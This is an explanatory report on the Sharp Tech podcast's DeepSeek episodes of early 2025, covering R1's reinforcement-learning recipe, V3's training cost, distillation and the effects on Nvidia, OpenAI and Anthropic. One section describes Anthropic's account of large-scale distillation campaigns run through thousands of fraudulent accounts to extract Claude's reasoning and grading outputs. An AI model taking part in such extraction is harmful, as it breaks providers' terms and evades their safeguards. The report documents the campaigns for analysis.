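# Sharp Tech's DeepSeek episodes of January and February 2025

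## The episodes and the news they discussed

Andrew Sharp and Ben Thompson host *Sharp Tech*, a podcast about the technology industry. Thompson also writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the strategy of technology companies. In January and February 2025 the show spent several episodes on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. DeepSeek had released language models close in quality to the best American ones, let anyone download them, and reported training costs that looked very low. Much of the discussion draws on the "DeepSeek FAQ", Thompson's Stratechery article of 27 January 2025, the day US technology shares fell heavily.

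### What DeepSeek had released

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, over Christmas 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, and much of the later argument about costs started from that figure. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported two days later that the release had caused alarm.

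R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. This helps most in mathematics, coding and logic. OpenAI's o1 worked the same way and, according to Thompson, was the only such model on the market before R1. But OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and charged for access. R1 has open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on a machine of their choice, although DeepSeek did not release the training data.

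DeepSeek made two reasoning models, and Thompson thought the less polished one, R1-Zero, was more important. It began as V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions. DeepSeek then trained it using only reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores, and shifts toward whatever scored well. According to Stratechery, DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, code and logic and had it try several answers to each. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the right format, with its thinking written out.

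The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the two right answers. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

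This recipe is notable for how much DeepSeek left out. Earlier chatbots had depended on people to rate answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but DeepSeek did without human raters. It also didn't grade the individual steps of an argument, or search through possible continuations as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had done with moves.

DeepSeek measured the effect on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can mark them. According to the R1 paper, which Thompson quotes at length, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers let it answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%, level with a September 2024 version of o1. The later version of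 the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, gives the same starting score and the same 86.7%, but a higher final single-attempt score of 77.9%.

The researchers also described an "aha moment" partway through training, when the model began to reconsider its first approach to a problem and to spend more of its answer doing so, though nobody had shown it how. Thompson read this as strong support for "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human expertise. His reading needs qualifying because the model developed its reasoning without worked examples during this stage of training, but may have learned from some earlier. V3-Base could already solve some of the AIME problems before the reinforcement learning started, and Thompson himself suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on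 the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

R1-Zero was also hard to use. Its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. To get R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and added several stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of starter examples.
2. It ran the same kind of reinforcement learning as before.
3. It had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the good ones, combined them with V3's data on writing, factual questions and similar subjects, and retrained V3-Base on the mixture.
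4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on prompts of all kinds.

DeepSeek reported that the finished model performed about as well as the December 2024 version of o1. Thompson agreed that R1 was competitive but thought talk of a Chinese lead was overstated, because OpenAI had by then demonstrated o3, a much stronger reasoning model. He wrote that DeepSeek led in efficiency, which is different from leading overall.

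### The weekend before 27 January

V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month, and R1 for a week, before the markets reacted and most people outside the industry noticed. Gruber (2025), who co-hosts another podcast, *Dithering*, with Thompson, wrote that people only began to grasp the full repercussions over the weekend of 25 and 26 January.

DeepSeek's app, which was free and included R1, had meanwhile climbed to first place in Apple's App Store. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that switching from another chatbot was easy and that most people weren't in the habit of using one at all. The ranking is therefore good evidence that people were curious about the app, but weaker evidence that they would keep preferring it.

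On Monday 27 January, shares of US technology companies dropped. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, lost about $593 billion in market value, according to a Reuters headline in the show notes of The Verge's *DeepSeek, Stargate, and the new AI arms race*. Investors worried that customers might need fewer of Nvidia's chips if good models needed less computing power. They also argued over whether DeepSeek's numbers were real, as Substack's *DeepSeek Unstacked* recounts.

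In the FAQ, Thompson listed several reasons for the alarm. A Chinese lab had caught up with the leading American ones, although many Americans assumed that China was weaker at software. V3 had been cheap to train, and DeepSeek's models were cheap to run. DeepSeek had also done this despite the US export controls on advanced chips for China, which Thompson calls the chip ban. He thought the shock at China's progress was probably the biggest thing he had missed.

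He had covered the story early, sending subscribers an article on R1 on Tuesday 21 January. It discussed reinforcement learning and distillation, and mentioned the low cost and the implications for the chip ban. He stood by all of it, but wrote that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the wider debate, particularly about the United States and China.

Thompson had made the same mistake before. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. (The number refers to a generation of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Thompson was not surprised, because SMIC had made a 7-nanometer chip a year earlier, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips for other companies, had once shipped such chips in volume using the older type of lithography machine that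 SMIC already had. Intel had also made comparable chips with the older machines, but too many were faulty for it to make a profit. Officials in Washington were astonished, and by Thompson's account their reaction led to a dramatic expansion of the chip ban.

He expected something similar from DeepSeek. He wrote that the details of what the lab had done mattered less than the reaction and what it revealed about people's assumptions. The FAQ gives no evidence that surprise over one phone drove the later controls, and officials may have had other reasons to tighten rules first issued in 2022. But the comparison between the two reactions holds up well, because in both cases the technical facts were available to anyone who looked, and the shock came when a consumer product made them visible.

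Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek* reports that people in the technology industry called DeepSeek AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shook American confidence, and that President Trump called it a "wake-up call". In Stratechery's weekly summary, Andrew Sharp objected to the Sputnik comparison because DeepSeek had published most of its work. He wrote that it was as if the Russians had reached space "and then explained in great detail how they got there". Sharp granted that there were echoes, and thought the news was a healthy corrective to American complacency.

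The objection is sound as far as the technology goes. An American lab could read the papers, download the weights and copy what was useful, which nobody could do with a Soviet rocket. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in an interview quoted in the FAQ that the company lost nothing by publishing and that it helped attract talented people. DeepSeek did not release its training data, so its explanation was incomplete. But people who invoked Sputnik were often talking about the American response, and in that sense the comparison is close to Thompson's own point about the Huawei phone.

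### The episodes

*Sharp Tech* is part of the Stratechery Plus bundle, which costs $15 a month or $150 a year according to the podcast's show notes. The full episodes of 30 January and 27 February are public, and the others in the table have short public previews. This account is based on the published descriptions and show notes, Stratechery's weekly summaries, and the articles the hosts discussed. The dates and lengths come from the podcast directory Metacast.

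| Date (2025) | Speakers | Public audio | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Sharp and Thompson | 14 minutes | Subscribers |
| 27 January | Sharp and Thompson | 12 minutes | Subscribers |
| 30 January | Sharp and Thompson | 1 hour 16 minutes | Free |
| 19 February | Thompson and Bill Bishop | 16 minutes | Subscribers |
| 27 February | Sharp and Thompson | 1 hour 26 minutes | Free |

The 23 January episode, the show's 200th, came out before the DeepSeek panic and covered DeepSeek last. According to Mofibo's description of the episode, titled *(Preview) The End of OpenAI and Microsoft*, the main subject was Stargate, the data-center company that OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank had just announced, and its implications for OpenAI's relations with Microsoft. Sharp's main takeaway was that both companies had chosen rational directions, even if the tension between them was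 becoming personal. The hosts also discussed Stargate's risks, the prospect of "PhD-level agents" within two or three years, and the lessons of DeepSeek's success. Thompson wrote in the FAQ that he had expanded on DeepSeek's low costs on *Sharp Tech*, most likely in this episode. If so, the show discussed those costs days before they moved the market.

By Monday the whole program was about DeepSeek. Sharp Tech's *(Preview) 72 Hours of DeepSeek Hysteria, What DeepSeek Means for Big Tech* (2025) came out on the same day as the FAQ and covers much of the same ground: the cost of developing models, DeepSeek's gains in efficiency, the consequences for large technology companies and the future of export controls. The episode's description also calls the heightened scrutiny of DeepSeek a "coping mechanism", presumably referring to doubts about the lab's cost figure. That is a remark about the doubters'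 motives and doesn't show that they were wrong. Thompson gave a better answer in the FAQ, where he worked through the arithmetic.

Three days later, the hosts discussed listeners' emails in Sharp Tech's *The End of DeepSeek Week* (2025). The subtitle includes "Moneyball for AI", and the description compares DeepSeek to the Oakland A's and Big Tech to the Red Sox. In the early 2000s, the A's, a baseball team with little money, won games by using statistics to find undervalued players. The richer Boston Red Sox adopted this approach and won the championship in 2004. The analogy suggests that the companies with the most computing power may benefit most from DeepSeek's methods. This fits the "bullish possibilities for American AI firms" that Sharp mentioned in his summary.

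Another topic was "video game history and coding to the metal". Coding to the metal means writing instructions close to the hardware to get more out of it, as DeepSeek's engineers had done with Nvidia's H800, a chip weakened for sale in China. The hosts also answered questions about distillation, the demand for computing and electrical power, and the long wait for new AI products from Silicon Valley. They finished with export controls, and the show notes link to an essay on that subject by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek.

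By 6 February, the hosts had moved on to Deep Research, OpenAI's new tool for writing reports, as Rangoola and Sharp noted in that week's summary.

Sharp Tech returned to DeepSeek on 19 February. With Sharp on paternity leave, Thompson recorded a joint episode with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism and normally appears with Sharp on the podcast *Sharp China*. The episode, titled *Xi Jinping and China's Tech Companies* on Sharp China, began with a symposium for private companies and Xi's rapprochement with the technology industry, then turned to a connection between DeepSeek and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Sharp Tech show notes point to an article by Thompson on xAI's new model, Grok 3. Stratechery's summary for the week, by Rangoola, describes the model as a sign of Nvidia's power and a reason for rivals to spend more. The episode probably contrasted the two companies,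 since DeepSeek had made efficient use of weak chips while xAI had bought strong ones in bulk. Most of the rest was what the description calls an "extended debate" on the chip ban, including whether the United States could still change course, and a worried discussion of Taiwan.

The last episode, Sharp Tech's *AI Promises and Chip Precariousness, Policy Recommendations and a Changing World* (2025), also centered on Taiwan. Sharp and Thompson discussed a new Stratechery article in which Thompson argued, in Rangoola's summary, that the United States would be safer if China could develop its AI industry with chips from Taiwan, because China would then depend on the island as much as America does. The hosts covered the geography, the recent history of US chip policy, and their concerns about both parts of the proposal, which were to lift the ban on chips and impose stricter controls on the equipment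 for making them. Trump's team, however, wanted to toughen the existing controls, according to a Bloomberg report linked in the show notes. In an update that same week, Thompson conceded that ending the ban might be a mistake, but hoped that those who wanted a stricter ban would admit that they could be wrong too.

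## What DeepSeek's training cost and what distillation contributed

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million for V3's final training run. It multiplied the total hours its H800 chips ran by $2, the hourly rental price it assumed for each chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
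| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text, took more than 95% of the training hours. DeepSeek finished it in about 54 days with 2,048 chips. Post-training then turned the model into a chatbot. Right after stating the cost, DeepSeek noted that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs.

### Whether so few hours were enough

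Some people thought even the final run must have cost more. Thompson replied that the burden of proof was on the doubters, because anyone who understood V3's design could do the arithmetic.

The calculation counts FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word): two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

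6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pre-training hours come to 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second. Thompson put the cluster's peak speed at 3.97 billion billion operations a second, or about 1,900 trillion per chip. DeepSeek therefore needed less than a fifth of its chips' theoretical peak. Using Thompson's higher figure of 333 billion operations per token, rather than 222 billion, raises that share to only about 27%.

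Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gets 23% from the same calculation, because it assumes a slower version of the H800. The research group found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

Outsiders can check V3's size by downloading it, but they can't check how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Even if DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, its chips would have needed to run at only about 35% of the peak Thompson cited.

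### How DeepSeek saved computing power

The mixture-of-experts design probably reduced V3's training cost the most. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token, so V3 uses only about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token. That ratio overstates the saving, since a conventional model would not need 671 billion parameters to match V3. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, is a fairer comparison. According to Epoch AI, it took around twice as much computing to train as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks.

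Models of this kind are hard to train because the router may send most of the text to a few experts and leave the others idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on an adjustable number added to each expert's score in the router, which it lowered when the expert was receiving too much text and raised when the expert was receiving too little.

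V3 also needs less memory for attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of a text. Models normally store numbers for every earlier token to avoid computing them again. A standard model with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, but V3 stores a compressed set of 576. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction at about 93% compared with standard attention, and V3's dimensions imply 98%. The compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than the $5.576 million training figure.

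DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the numbers scaled along with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, and it also regularly added up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. According to Patel and colleagues, American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, so this was less novel than the attention method.

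The remaining problem was traffic between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. Epoch AI estimated that, without countermeasures, one leg would have taken 11 days and all the traffic could have taken longer than the entire training run. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and scheduled the transfers to happen while the chips were calculating. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic, and wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips.

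The H800's handicap was its link to other chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the link carried around 100 gigabytes a second, against 225 for the H100, the stronger chip from which Nvidia derived the H800. Thompson's *DeepSeek FAQ* (2025) wrongly says that many of DeepSeek's innovations made up for the H800's lack of memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that using the 20 expensive processing units in this way limited the chip's speed, and they asked manufacturers to build separate hardware for the job. Thompson instead took the 20 units as a sign that DeepSeek had computing power to spare.

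Sharp Tech's 30 January episode compared DeepSeek's work to "coding to the metal" and to programming for game consoles. The first comparison describes the communication code. The second fits because a console's hardware stays the same for years, so programmers get more out of it by learning its peculiarities, and DeepSeek's engineers had a similar reason to study the H800. Such work loses value when the hardware changes, and Nvidia had already announced that its next chips would support a way of scaling numbers much like the one DeepSeek had built in software.

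The baseball comparison fits DeepSeek's mixture of experts and compressed attention better, because a richer lab can adopt both. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy almost immediately whatever DeepSeek published. The comparison is weaker on finances, because the A's were short of money and DeepSeek probably was not.

### What the figure left out

Patel and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the weakened versions. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it had grown out of. They estimated the total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They compared quoting $6 million as the cost of V3 to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They wrote that the compressed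 attention alone had taken a team several months to develop.

These are outsiders' estimates, and $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either, because the two companies also used the chips for trading, other research and serving customers. V3's final run needed only about 4% of them. The $5.576 million does include some hardware costs, since a rental price normally covers part of the cost of buying and powering a chip. Its large omissions are salaries and the chip time spent on experiments.

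Much of the confusion came from what people compared the figure to. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok objected to comparing the rental cost of one training run with what American companies spend on entire data centers. *DeepSeek*, a LessWrong post, complained that people were treating V3's direct computing cost as the full cost of creating R1.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted DeepSeek's reported training cost but denied that it changed the economics of AI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after Sonnet was trained, and he counted its weaker performance as another factor of two. Ordinary progress should therefore have produced a model like V3 for about an eighth of Sonnet's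 cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, an eighth would be $3.75 million, less than DeepSeek reported.

The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated the gain from better algorithms at only 1.68 times a year, though that left out hardware and engineering, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since. At the older rate, the expected cost of matching the same $30 million model would be about $9 million, and V3 would look unusually cheap. Amodei also ran a competing company. But Patel and colleagues cited a fourfold rate too, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. V3 was probably a very good example of a trend already under way. Amodei thought the new and important thing was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

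DeepSeek at first published no cost for R1. Epoch AI estimated that the step from V3 to R1 cost about $1 million, while Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was keeping quiet because the true amount of computing would show how many chips it had. DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported the figure as $294,000. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 147,000 chip hours, or about three days on a cluster the size of V3's. Adding V3's final run brings the total to about $5.9 million.

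### How distillation works

Distillation could have reduced what DeepSeek spent on research and data, but V3's final training run would have needed the same amount of computation wherever its text came from. DeepSeek could therefore have reported its training hours correctly and still have saved money by learning from other companies' models.

Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* explains the technique as using a large, expensive "teacher" model to train a "student" model for less. With a language model, it can go like this:

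1. A developer collects questions, for example 100,000 mathematics problems.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or unclear.
4. The student trains on the rest, so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

A company that owns the teacher can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contains much more information than the text alone. Outsiders usually get only the text, but they can have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

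Distillation isn't improper in itself, and DeepSeek openly used it with its own models. It used about 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason, and it used outputs from an R1-series model in V3's post-training.

Thompson suspected, without proof, that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and he would have found it odd if it hadn't. He thought the practice was widespread and that it explained why so many models were approaching the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4o. American companies forbade it in their terms of service, but he saw no way to stop it except by cutting off access, since anyone who can use a model can record its answers.

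Thompson saw in this a free-rider problem, in which the leading labs pay to advance the technology and everyone else can copy much of the result cheaply. He acknowledged that the leaders also benefit, since they distill their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. The argument is convincing for skills that a student model can learn from examples, but weaker for pre-training. A student model needs a strong base before a few hundred thousand examples help much, and building V3's base took nearly all of the computing that DeepSeek counted in its cost figure.

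### The accusations and the replies

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but conceded that V3's training data came from the web and so included existing AI-generated text. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports a stronger admission, that V3's data contained "a significant number" of responses from OpenAI's systems, though DeepSeek described their inclusion as incidental.

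The denial covers R1's reasoning and is fairly credible on that point. OpenAI's o1 showed users only its final answers, so there was little reasoning for DeepSeek to copy. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who refereed the paper, could not rule out copying but told Scientific American that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without it. The question is more open for V3. Nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect the training data, and model-generated text that others had posted online would look much the same as text DeepSeek had collected on purpose.

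Anthropic made a more specific accusation a year later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese labs. It said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning, grades for answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic identified the campaigns from unusual patterns of use and account data. New accounts kept replacing those it banned, which supports Thompson's view that distillation is hard to stop.

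DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total. If each exchange yielded 8,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumed for R1's fine-tuning samples, 150,000 exchanges would total 1.2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of a percent of V3's pre-training text. That could not have replaced pre-training, but it could have mattered in fine-tuning, where R1 used only about 800,000 samples. Anthropic did not link the traffic to V3 or R1, however, so its findings don't establish how DeepSeek built the models that caused the alarm in January 2025. Anthropic supports export controls and used these findings to argue for them.

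The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the market reaction to that of January 2025. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

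Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution late in training. V3's entire post-training took 5,000 chip hours, or under three hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Moonshot could have done something similar in two weeks, though that is no evidence that it did.

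China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation as baseless, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research, but named none. Open weights would make this easy, since an American lab could run the models on its own machines without anyone noticing. If the ministry is right, American and Chinese companies are free riding on each other's work, although the lab with the best model still has the most to lose.

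## What cheaper models meant for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic

In his FAQ on Stratechery, Thompson discussed the companies that stood to gain or lose from DeepSeek's cheap, open models. Many of his forecasts were specific enough to check almost two years later.

### Nvidia and the demand for chips

Nvidia had just lost almost $600 billion in market value. Thompson said the company had two moats, or advantages that rivals find hard to copy. One is CUDA, the software most programmers use to write code for AI models, which works only on Nvidia's chips. The other is Nvidia's lead in linking many chips so that they act as one large processor. Because of these advantages, American labs had little reason to spend months making their code efficient when they could buy a bigger system from Nvidia.

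DeepSeek showed that heavy optimization could produce excellent results on chips with slow links, so paying Nvidia more was no longer the only way to get a better model. Thompson thought this opened up alternatives to Nvidia for inference, the running of a finished model. A customer might use a single chip from AMD, a rival chip designer, and AMD's weakness in linking chips would then not matter. Reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering, also made it more worthwhile to design chips for inference alone.

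These threats had limits. DeepSeek wrote PTX code for jobs CUDA did not allow, but PTX, like CUDA, runs only on Nvidia's chips, so some of the lab's cleverest work made it more dependent on Nvidia. Running a model on a single chip was realistic only for models much smaller than V3. At 8 bits each, V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes, while the Apple chips that Thompson praised for their large memory had at most 192.

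Thompson also saw reasons for demand to continue. DeepSeek's methods might achieve more on stronger chips, and reasoning models get better answers by using more computation. Cheaper inference should also lead people to use more of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument in a late-night post, which Thompson took as a message to the stock market.

Nadella called it the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Whether total spending rises depends on how much use grows when the price falls. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on 100 billion tokens at $10 per million. If the price falls 90% to $1 per million, its spending will rise only if it buys more than 1 trillion tokens a year.

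| Growth in use | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 500 billion | $0.5 million |
| Tenfold | 1 trillion | $1 million |
| Twentyfold | 2 trillion | $2 million |

Spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Reasoning models make that growth easier to reach, because a model that writes 5,000 tokens to answer a question that used to take 500 increases use tenfold with no new customers.

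Nvidia sells chips rather than tokens, so its sales can grow with a smaller rise in use than token sellers would need to offset a 90% price cut. Thompson believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been charging well above their costs. If part of the price cut came out of their profits, and the chip time needed per token fell by only 80%, demand for chips would rise once use grew more than fivefold.

Nobody knew in January 2025 how strongly demand would respond. Thompson expected the paradox to hold in the long run, but wrote that DeepSeek cast significant doubt on the most optimistic near-term forecasts for Nvidia. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, recommended a more pessimistic essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, which set out the case for betting against the shares. Emanuel gave Nvidia four moats rather than two, adding its reliable Linux drivers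 and a flywheel effect in which success pays for further investment. He nevertheless concluded that the whole industry seemed to have bought far more computing power than it needed.

Nvidia's sales since then are strong evidence against that conclusion. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers, 110% more than a year before. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. If cheaper models had weakened the moats, Nvidia would probably have had to cut its prices, which would have reduced its margin.

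The customers were largely the companies that investors had expected to cut back. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of the data-center revenue came from hyperscale customers, the operators of the largest cloud and internet services. At that pace they would spend about $240 billion a year with Nvidia, not counting buildings, electricity and chips of their own design.

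The figures fit the Jevons argument but don't prove it, because customers also buy chips to train stronger models and to prepare for demand they expect later. Greater use still seems to be part of the explanation. In *Anthropic’s Skyrocketing Revenue, A Contract Compromise?, Nvidia Earnings*, Thompson attributed a dramatic increase in demand for Nvidia's chips to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

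### OpenAI and the value of ChatGPT

OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, and now a Chinese lab had matched it and published the weights. Thompson took this as a sign of commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and compete on price. He thought commoditization was also driving Microsoft and OpenAI apart, because Microsoft had little reason to pay for a $100 billion data center if competitors could match the models trained there long before the equipment wore out.

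He did not think OpenAI was finished, because it had ChatGPT. The company had become a consumer business by accident, and a popular product can make money from subscriptions and advertising even if its model is ordinary. OpenAI could also hope to be the first to build AI that improves itself, which might bring returns that later companies could not share.

Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, makes the case for advertising in more detail. ChatGPT had just passed 400 million weekly users. OpenAI kept its best models for paying customers, so many people who were impressed by DeepSeek's free app had never seen what OpenAI could do. With advertising, OpenAI could afford to give everyone its best models and earn money from people who would never subscribe. Thompson thought no consumer technology company could reach the whole world without advertising. The obvious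 risk is that users will trust a chatbot's recommendations less when advertisers are paying for it.

Sharp listed "frustrations with OpenAI" among the subjects of the 30 January episode. A critique of the company that Thompson had published that week probably gives a good idea of these frustrations. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson's OpenAI critique* (2025), he argued that nonprofit governance and a culture of caution had slowed OpenAI's products. He guessed that it spent $50 million to $100 million a year on safety teams whose main work was to impose cultural norms.

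Thompson's clearest example was o1's hidden reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning to help it monitor the model and to keep competitors from taking its ideas. R1's users could see its reasoning, which Thompson thought made them trust it more and taught them to write better prompts. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had displayed its reasoning weeks earlier without attracting comparable attention, so visible reasoning alone can't explain R1's success. Thompson's own account of distillation also supports OpenAI's concern about competitors.

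Thompson's confidence in ChatGPT was justified. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, about three times as many as ChatGPT had when he called for advertising. ChatGPT had already passed 800 million weekly users when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements, so it could grow very large without them. His point that advertising could pay for the best models on the free version is harder to dismiss, because every answer costs OpenAI money.

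Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in spring 2026, more than OpenAI despite OpenAI's huge audience, and that Anthropic expected to reach positive cash flow sooner.

### Anthropic and the price of access

Thompson had called Anthropic "probably the biggest loser of the weekend". Its chatbot, Claude, had found few users outside San Francisco. Anthropic was doing better with its API, which lets customers connect their software to the model and pay by the token. But customers can often switch to another company's API with small changes to their code, so Thompson considered the API business the most exposed to commoditization. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to lose their large margins on it.

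That would follow if customers found the models good enough to choose by price. Within a month Thompson wrote that a company could still keep its margins if it had cheaper infrastructure, as Google did, if it controlled the relationship with a mass of users, as OpenAI could, or if its models stayed better than the rest. He suggested Claude's coding skill as a possible example of the last. By mid-2025, when Stratechery published *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, he thought Anthropic had a very strong position with developers, although he warned that companies like the maker of the coding tool Cursor could easily move to a better model.

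The exception for quality mattered more than the rule. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1,127% more than a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of the money came from customers paying for tokens, the business that Thompson had thought weakest. Annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion by 31 October 2026, with the later figure reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Futurum Group objected that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that subtract their partners' share. The accounting method affects comparisons with rivals, but it could hardly produce a twelvefold increase in a year.

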